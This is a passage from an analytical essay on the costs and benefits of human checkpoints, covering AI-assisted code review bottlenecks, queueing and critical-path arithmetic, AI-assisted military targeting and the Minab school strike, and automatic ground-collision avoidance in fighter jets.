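There is therefore no confirmed rule that could still be in force. If the 90-day reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it would have ended in early June unless Amazon extended it. In October 2026 the company published a memo about its revised guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) reasons in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that any definition of good AI-assisted engineering would look outdated within a year, so Amazon prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. A permanent sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would fit awkwardly with that reasoning but would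 not contradict it.

Amazon's explanation of the March incidents supports limiting how far errors spread more than it supports requiring extra sign-off. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so the error got past a person. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineering team's mistake have a "broader impact than it should have". Senior engineers might have caught the mistake if they had time to check it properly, but their approval would not limit how far a bad change spread once they had let it through.

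### When a pause costs more than it saves

Delay also slows down repairs and defences. Cloudflare argues that it has to update its bot file often and rapidly because attackers change their tactics quickly. Fast distribution also ended the outage. Engineers queued an older, working file, and most services were running normally six minutes after they finished testing it. If each new file had taken an hour to reach the whole network, the replacement would have taken an hour too.

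Suppose a bad file causes one three-hour outage a year, and a half-hour trial on a few machines would catch nine in ten such files. The trial would prevent an average of 2.7 hours of outage a year, but most of the network would always be using information about bots that is half an hour older. The trial is worthwhile if a year of slightly outdated protection does less harm than 2.7 hours of outage, which may not be the case for a company under constant attack.

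A pause is likely to cost more than it saves in three situations:

- Harm is already under way and the proposed action would stop it. Every minute that Knight stayed connected to the market cost it about $10 million.
- Nothing useful can arrive during the wait, as with a Patriot crew that has only its computer to go on.
- The action is cheap to reverse and acting late would be very costly, as when the Strategic Air Command had its bombers start their engines in June 1980.

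The pause helps most before an action that is hard to undo and not urgent, such as deleting a live environment or installing new trading code days before anyone needs it.

This suggests making machines slow to start actions and quick to stop them, but it isn't always clear which actions count as stopping. Knight's technicians presumably thought they were returning to a safe state when they removed the new code, but this spread the fault to seven more servers. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have ended the losses whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

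Organisations must also choose how much delay to build in before they know what kind of emergency they will face. Cloudflare's engineers investigated for about two hours before they were confident that the file was responsible. If the attack they first suspected had been real, they might have needed to send new defences to every machine within minutes, through the same kind of rapid distribution that had spread the fault.

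## The critical-path argument: what removing the slowest step does to the others

Organisations mostly remove human checkpoints to save time. One objection has nothing to do with the errors a reviewer might catch, because it concerns what the extra speed does to the rest of the process:

1. A process can go no faster than its slowest chain of dependent steps.
2. Human review is often the slowest step in that chain.
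3. Without the review, another step becomes the limit.
4. Nobody built that step for the load it now gets.
5. The system is therefore vulnerable at that step.

Most of this is true of many real processes, but the conclusion is doubtful because a step can limit how fast a system works without being able to bring it down.

### Taking thirty minutes out of an hour

The critical path is an idea from project planning. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) traces it to a scheduling project that the chemical company DuPont began in December 1956 and carried out with the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) presented the method to engineers who had to coordinate research, design, procurement and construction. A planner lists every task, how long it takes and which tasks must finish before it can start, then finds the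 critical path, which is the chain of tasks that can't run late without delaying the whole project. Any other task has some float, meaning it can run late by a certain amount without causing a delay.

In an invented example, a bank takes 60 minutes to pay out a loan. Software assembles the application in 5 minutes, a program checks the documents in 10, an employee takes 30 to approve the loan, and the payment system takes 15 to send the money. Without the approval, the loan takes 30 minutes. The payment step then takes up half of the total time instead of a quarter, although it still takes 15 minutes.

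Removing the approval saves less time if another step runs at the same time. Suppose the bank also needs a credit agency's report, which takes 25 minutes and arrives while the employee is reading the file. Removing the approval then saves only 5 minutes. Before the change, the report could arrive 5 minutes late without delaying the loan. Now every minute of lateness delays it, even though the agency has no more work than before.

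Amdahl's law gives the general limit. In the form taught by Saylor Academy, it is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the step that gets faster, s is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. The bank's approval takes half the time, so p is 0.5. If the employee learns to approve a loan in 10 minutes, s is 3 and the process is 1.5 times as fast. Removing the approval makes s infinite, and S reaches its maximum of 2.

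Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) is about computers that divide work among many processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run one after another. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds, so extra processors could make a program at most five to seven times as fast.

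Amdahl's law assumes the amount of work stays the same. If the bank pays out as many loans as before, only faster, the payment system's load doesn't change. The load rises only if the approval step had been limiting the number of loans as well as delaying each one.

The step that takes longest doesn't always limit how many loans a bank can make. If an employee needs 30 minutes to approve each loan, one employee can approve 2 an hour. A payment system that handles one loan at a time might pay out 4 an hour, so removing the approval can double the number of loans if enough customers are waiting. With three employees, the bank can approve 6 an hour, so the payment system is already the bottleneck. Removing the approval still saves each customer half an hour, but the bank can't pay out any more loans than before.

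Eliyahu Goldratt centred his theory of constraints on the moving bottleneck. He introduced the theory in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a struggling factory. He advised managers to find the step that limits output, get as much as possible out of it, pace the other steps to match, and add capacity if that isn't enough. Once another step becomes the limit, they should turn to that one. Goldratt treated this shift as an ordinary part of running a factory. A manager who followed his advice would check the payment system's capacity before removing the approvers.

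### How a busy step becomes a fragile one

If the next step does get more work, it can become fragile well before it reaches its capacity. The simplest model of a queue has one server, which might be a person or a machine. Cases arrive at random, on average λ (lambda) per hour, and the server can complete μ (mu) per hour on average, though some cases take longer than others. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time a case spends waiting and being processed is:

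Mean time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table applies this to a step that can handle 10 cases an hour. The last column divides the backlog from a one-hour stoppage by the spare capacity available to clear it.

| Arrivals per hour | Capacity used | Mean time per case | Time to catch up after a one-hour stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | about 1 hour |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | about 4 hours |
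| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | about 9 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | about 19 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | grows without limit | never |

Going from 5 arrivals an hour to 9 adds 80% to the load but makes each case take five times as long at the next step. If the removed approval had taken 30 minutes, each case saves that time but spends 48 more minutes at the next step. It finishes 18 minutes later than it used to, although the organisation completes 9 cases an hour instead of 5.

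Small faults also matter more at a busy step. If a software problem cuts its capacity from 10 cases an hour to 9.5, the mean time rises from 12 minutes to about 13 when 5 cases arrive an hour, but doubles from one hour to two when 9 arrive.

The formula assumes the server works at the same pace however long the queue gets. People often hurry when work piles up, which reduces the delay but causes more errors. Machines can do worse than the formula predicts if requests that time out rejoin the queue, as they did in the AWS outage. Cases that arrive at regular intervals, however, wait less than cases that arrive at random.

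A long queue becomes a safety problem when acting late is as bad as not acting, or when the step starts dropping cases it has no room to hold. A borrower who waits an extra hour loses very little, but an operator who reaches a chemical-plant alarm an hour late might as well have missed it.

### Why a bottleneck need not be a single point of failure

A bottleneck limits how much a system can do, but it isn't necessarily a single point of failure, which is a part whose loss stops the whole system. Three clerks with a long line of customers are a bottleneck, but if one of them falls ill, the line still moves at two-thirds of its usual speed. The address record for AWS's database was a single point of failure but not a bottleneck, since it caused no delays until it failed.

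The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, popular in the theory of constraints, makes it easy to confuse the step that limits a process's speed with the step where it is most likely to fail.

Another problem with the argument's conclusion is that removing the approval can't turn the payment system into a single point of failure for paying out loans. It already was one, because the bank's steps are in series.

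What can change is how often the next step fails and how much each failure costs. For the critical-path argument to reach its conclusion, there must be no alternative route around that step, and at least one of the following must also be true:

- **The step has lost its slack.** It used to absorb small faults and busy hours, and now it can't, in a process where lateness does real harm.
- **The review had been hiding the step's errors.** For example, the approver may have sent back every application with a badly formatted account number, so nobody knew that these crash the payment system.

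Removing the review created a new weakness by eliminating slack. It also exposed an existing flaw, the crash over account numbers, which the bank could fix with a few lines of code to reject the numbers that trigger it.

An alternative route must be able to carry the load, which manual processing could not do in the British air traffic control failure. The same problem can develop gradually as a process speeds up. A manual procedure that handles 5 cases an hour is a full substitute when 5 arrive each hour, but it covers just over half of them when 9 arrive.

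### A company that doubled its code changes

Software development has some of the best measurements of how bottlenecks move from one step to another, because its tools record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it was added to the main code. A programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

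He and colleagues attribute only part of this to the AI tools. Their main estimate is that the tools made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two methods that compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started using the tools give roughly 1.15, with weak statistical support. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Among pull requests that received written comments from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, and more than about 114 hours at the peak. This supports the claim that human review is often the slowest step, at least once a machine is doing much of the writing.

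The company then sent many changes around the queue, using AI reviewers and, towards the end, automatic approval.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

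Bypassing review made the process faster overall, as the critical-path argument predicts. Changes that still received written human comments remained slower than before the surge, with one in ten taking more than about 73 hours in 2026. A rule requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change, like the one Amazon denies introducing, would have added work at the step that was already slowing this company down.

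The study doesn't identify which step became the next bottleneck, and it found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the company was probably reversing more than twice as many changes a month. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. However, each developer was submitting about 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and the data can't show whether these repaired old defects or ones that the AI tools had introduced.

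He and colleagues had no records of outages or other incidents, so their study can't show whether the company became more fragile. If it did, overload at the next step is only one possible cause. The AI reviewers may also miss the errors that the AI tools make when writing code, which would be a common-cause failure that adding capacity at later steps wouldn't fix.

Data from open-source projects can partly show whether people review AI-written changes less because a machine wrote them or because there are so many. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor,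 which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

This fits He and colleagues' finding that a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes that month. Volume therefore seems to matter more than who or what wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits* can't settle the question, because it counts only AI use that leaves a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests produced by a person working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster than core members did, so in some projects familiarity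 with the code doesn't determine who gets the lighter check.

### From writing code to releasing software

After a change is merged, somebody still has to assemble the changes into a version that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens at these later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

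The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of all three, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
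| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

MIT Sloan's summary of the study contrasts a 180% rise in coding activity, measured in commits, with a 30% rise in releases. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes commits by agents working alone, which can't publish releases. Without those commits, coding activity rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

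Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the output of the step before it with human effort. If the earlier step produces A times as much and the human effort stays the same, the later step produces G times as much:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ (theta) reflects how much the step depends on the earlier output, and σ (sigma) measures how easily that output can substitute for human effort. The autocomplete results fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ about −3. Even if A is infinite, G can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Unlimited lines of code would therefore produce at most 59% more finished files and, after all five later steps, only about 9% more releases.

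If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. The maximum gain at one step would then be 4 instead of 1.59, so human effort limits output more in the fitted model than it would under Amdahl's law with the same weight.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat its fit as suggestive. The model uses the same two values at every step and assumes that people don't shift their effort to wherever work is piling up. The smaller effect on releases could have causes other than overworked humans. AI tools may write more lines of code for the same job, although that wouldn't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Developers may prefer to put more changes into each release, or may have been experimenting with projects they never meant to publish.

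The study better supports the idea that the bottleneck moves. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while newer agents can also open pull requests themselves. Agents working alone increased the number of pull requests by about 72% but the number of commits by only 34%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as the tools improve.

The slowest step may already have moved beyond the developers. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but new apps as a group attracted no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them. If people's time is the limit, writing and reviewing code faster won't get more software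 used.

None of these figures is a count of failures, and ratings and downloads are only indirect evidence of quality. A lack of downloads is commercially disappointing, but it doesn't show that the process that produced the app has become fragile.

The people who test the software before release may have more work. Commits rose by about 140% and releases by 30%, so if all the extra commits were released, each release would contain nearly twice as many. Testers would then have about twice as much to check each time, and a bad release would be harder to trace to one change. But if most of the extra commits are in projects that nobody releases, the testers' work has hardly changed, and the errors in those commits can't harm users.

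## AI-assisted military targeting: which steps carry the risk once review is shortened

In military targeting, as in programming, software that speeds up the early steps sends more work to the later ones. According to a CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), the US military used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a school in Minab, and reporters have since traced that error through several steps of the targeting process.

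### Who does what in the kill chain

The US military divides an attack into six steps, known as the kill chain. Staff find a possible target, fix its location and identity, and track it if it moves. In the target step, they choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and seek a commander's approval. Forces then engage the target, and analysts assess the result.

Much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage automatically. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, Maven gives possible targets a confidence score, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a person gives the final go-ahead. The military keeps the details secret, so this division of labour is approximate:

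| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix | Picks out objects in images, translates and sorts intelligence | Confirm what the object is |
| Track | Follows objects across video feeds | Judge what the behaviour means |
| Target | Ranks targets, suggests weapons | Approve or refuse the strike |
| Engage | Helps guide some weapons | Give the order |
| Assess | Helps estimate the damage | Investigate reports of civilian deaths |

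According to a count that circulated in July 2026, people fully control only two of the six steps. The count reached the news through *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive project by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties. The project openly describes a fictional attack. *Человек в контуре* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the count comes from a recent book on American military AI and applies only to some operations. In those operations, people took a direct part in two steps and partly supervised a third, and the other three ran automatically. The count therefore does not measure US practice in general.

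The number of steps that involve a person is a poor guide to how much control people have. In the fictional attack, an analyst can see an intercepted message but doesn't speak the dialect, and the translator is unavailable. The analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence that a man belongs to the enemy army.

In an interview in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now cites an Associated Press investigation of Israeli targeting in which a language model confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload". The error put people on a target list until someone checked and caught it.

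### From 2,000 people to 20

The speed claim that began the debate comes from a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compared about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps with some 2,000 who did similar work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* describes this as reducing a team of 2,000 to 20, but the two groups worked in different periods. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency in charge of Project Maven, said the small team outperformed the large one. Neither version of the claim addresses whether 20 people catch as many errors as 2,000.

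Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes that figure as an objective, while *Project Maven*, a personal web page, describes it as the rate at which Maven was already producing recommendations. The same page cites an officer's estimate that one analyst could process about 80 possible targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. If that is right, Maven cuts the analyst's time per target from two minutes to about 45 seconds.

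A gain of 2.7 times per analyst is far smaller than the hundredfold reduction in staff. Less clerical work may explain part of the difference. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

In the Iran war, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reported hitting 1,000 targets on the first day. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic.

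| | Targets per hour |
|---|---|
| One analyst without Maven (estimate) | 30 |
| One analyst with Maven (estimate) | 80 |
| Maven as a whole (claimed) | 1,000 |
| Struck in Iran, first day | about 42 |
| Struck in Iran, over 96 hours | about 21 |

If Maven can produce 1,000 targets an hour, it was not the bottleneck in Iran, and with enough staff the military could have checked each target for longer without striking fewer. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 25 people one 40-hour week. The planners may not have had a week, because the order for the assault came in late February and the strikes began on the 28th. But fixed sites can be in a database for years before anyone attacks them, and staff can recheck them at any time.

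### Where the extra load goes

The expected number of wrong strikes depends on three things:

Wrong strikes = targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that every check misses

In a hypothetical example, a military considers 100 targets a day, 1% of them are wrong, and its checks miss 20% of the wrong ones, so it makes one wrong strike every five days on average. If it considers 1,000 targets a day, still with 1% wrong, and hurried checks miss 60% of those, it makes six wrong strikes a day, or thirty times as many. The higher volume multiplies wrong strikes by ten and the weaker review multiplies them by three, so the increase can happen even if the software is as accurate as before.

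**Identification** takes on some of the extra work because better detection gives people more objects to judge. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how, during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software worked correctly at the find step and people made the error at the next step, identification.

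Software can also misidentify objects. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in the desert. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it reflects missed vehicles, false detections or both.

**Target databases and no-strike lists** (records of places that forces must not attack) are used more without being maintained more. They failed long before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had the wrong location for their intended target and that none of the databases used to check it listed the embassy at its current address.

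**Collateral-damage estimation** depends on the same records. Staff base their estimate of how many civilians a strike would harm partly on the building's function. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate can be too low even when the calculation is correct. The estimate is useful as a separate check only if someone looks at who actually uses the building.

**Communications links** matter because a late correction has to reach the people launching the weapon, and an enemy may be jamming their signals.

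**Damage assessment** could show a military its error rate. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said that algorithms had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication it had been used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Without records of that technology, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

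Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived in December 2017, and he found no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase doesn't show that Maven caused the harm, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180, most of them children. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

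The Pentagon has not published the findings of the investigation it began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that they were still unreleased. Most of what follows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN in July and Bloomberg in September.

The basic error is fairly clear. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base by 2016, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays CNN's report. Images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted walls. Several checks could have caught the error:

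| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst's note in 2019 | The analyst recorded changes to the site in a system with no link to the main database |
| Later reviews of the building | Nobody updated the main database |
| Warnings on old records | Senior commanders approved some flagged targets anyway |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to detect outdated intelligence, but it didn't |
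| Civilian-harm staff | None of them reviewed the site |

The note and the satellite images were separate information of the kind that let missile-warning officers recognize false alarms in 1979 and 1980. But the planners of the Minab strike worked from a database that did not contain the note, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* points out that faster processing could not correct for information it never received.

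CNN and Bloomberg emphasise different failures. According to CNN's sources, the targeting system warned that some records were out of date, and commanders went ahead for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources say that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. If commanders overrode a warning, better software would not have helped unless it could also block the strike. If staff relied on a check that Maven did not perform, they needed to know its limits. It would also help to know how many records carried a warning, because if nearly all of them did, commanders had little reason to doubt this record in particular.

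The strike also came after deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. According to SAN, ProPublica found that the administration had eliminated about 90% of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, then restored a few posts.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the Minab school strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman who dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work and accused only Iran of war crimes.

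### What part AI played

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* noted in September that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in this strike.

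The evidence better supports an indirect role, though it comes from unnamed officials. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare target lists, including checking whether each target suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in minutes. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, lists excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, the accelerated process and the staff cuts. If these accounts are right, AI contributed by letting staff approve an old record faster and by giving them the impression that something else had checked it.

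Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. Such a check might have caught the Minab error if it could read the 2019 note. If it read only the main database, it could have flagged the record's age, but CNN's sources say other warnings already did that.

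Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the strike, criticises early coverage for asking whether Claude, the language model used with Maven, had selected the school. Later reporting mostly supports that criticism. A planner with a paper copy of the same database could have made the same mistake, though probably not while assembling a list of 1,000 targets so quickly.

### What American rules require

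The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review some human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

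The directive does not require a person in the loop for every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, so it barely covers software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. The military could have followed the directive fully at Minab and still struck the school.

The clearest policy change in 2026 came in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed". Lyngaas reported in May that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions to kill but sets no explicit limits on where the military may use AI in the kill chain. DiNapoli (2026), an Army major, argues in the law-journal article *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should aim for meaningful human control instead of asking whether a person is in or on the loop.

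### Arguments over human review

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the Army War College, argue that human approval will degrade AI-enabled systems in high-intensity war. When many drones and sensors must act together, even a short delay leaves later decisions out of date. They also expect overloaded officers to approve recommendations in batches, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. Their best evidence is an Israeli intelligence officer's account of Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as possible targets. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

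The Lavender testimony shows that hurried review can be worthless, but not that the machine would do better alone. Hill and Gerras offer no measurements of strikes with and without human approval. Their argument about delay is strongest for moving targets and incoming attacks, as with the Patriot crews in 2003, and weak for a building that has stood in the same place for years. Removing the final approver at Minab would not have corrected the wrong record in the database.

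The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could get waivers, and the rule would exclude time-critical defensive systems. ARI's best argument is that a legal minimum would make human involvement the default before the military designs its weapons and tactics to work without it.

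Five seconds is very little time, though. The Lavender officer had 20 seconds and still considered himself only a stamp of approval. The rule also applies only to autonomous attacks, so it would not have covered Minab, where people approved the target. ARI's second proposal, which fits that case better, would require the Pentagon to obtain a standard document listing an AI system's known failure modes and appropriate uses before buying it. Central Command's staff might have learned from such a document that Maven did not check for outdated intelligence.

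Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." Retired General Joseph Votel, who once held Cooper's post, gives the best argument for using AI this way. Much of the available intelligence used to go unread because he had too few analysts, and AI lets analysts use it. Some of that material could have shown that civilians were present.

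Nobody has shown that these statements are false, but they reveal little about the quality of the review. People approved the Minab target, reportedly without any civilian-harm specialist examining it. Khlaaf says decision-support software differs only superficially from autonomous weapons in practice, because people under pressure accept its recommendations. Research on automation bias makes her argument plausible, but nobody has published how often American targeting staff reject Maven's recommendations, or how often those rejections are correct.

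Other critics want to end the practice. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports a June 2026 joint statement asking states and companies to stop using AI in kill chains. A halt would reduce the volume and speed of strikes, but it would not fix an outdated target database. Militaries would also lose the help with unread intelligence that Votel describes.

### An old weak point with fewer barriers behind it

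The available evidence suggests that AI increased the risk from an existing weakness in targeting. The Minab record had been wrong for about nine years, and human review had already failed to catch outdated target data before the 1999 Belgrade bombing. Such a record becomes a single point of failure when every later check, by a person or a program, relies on it. AI allowed staff to approve more targets in the same time, so more old records could reach a strike without anyone comparing them with recent images.

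The civilian-harm review might have caught the error, because its staff look for civilians instead of checking whether the database entry is valid. The government cut most of those posts as a staffing decision. The final human approval, which officials emphasise, stayed in place but did not stop the strike. A policy that protects only the final approval could therefore preserve only the checkpoint with the least independent information.

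One investigated strike can't show how common such errors are, and the investigation's findings are still unpublished. A new single point of failure could also still develop. If every US command replaces its own checks for outdated records with Maven's new functions, a gap in those functions will affect all the commands at once.

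## Cases where the human is the weak point

A human checkpoint can cause a disaster by delaying or blocking the right action, whereas the strike on the school in Minab was a wrong action that nobody stopped. If a machine needs a person's approval, it can't act in time when that person faints, loses the radio link or has too many other requests waiting. The person, or the connection to them, is then already a single point of failure, and removing the approval requirement can make the system safer.

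### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They can faint in a hard turn, when blood drains from the brain, or lose track of which way is up in cloud or at night. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, takes control long enough to prevent a crash. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system uses GPS and motion sensors to find the aircraft's position on the map and predict its path. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, converging chevrons appear on the pilot's display and a warning sounds shortly before the system takes over. The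 autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, according to an article from Edwards Air Force Base.

Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, which would be too late for a person. At constant speed, an aircraft pulling out of a dive loses this much height before it is level:

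Height lost = (v² / g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull in g. In a 30-degree dive at 600 knots, a 5-g pull uses about 1,050 feet of altitude, and each second of delay uses another 500. A warning that gave the pilot three seconds to react would have to sound at about 2,550 feet, so it would often interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose. The autopilot can wait until about 1,050 feet, plus a margin and the altitude lost while rolling upright. Because it reacts faster, it can rescue pilots who would respond too late and also interrupt fewer deliberate dives.

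In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The true failure rate under the test conditions is therefore probably below about 1 in 560.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in 12 incidents since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, the head of the company's Israeli branch, said in December 2026 that the totals were at least that high. She may have been repeating an older count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated official page, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Either count is about one aircraft a year.

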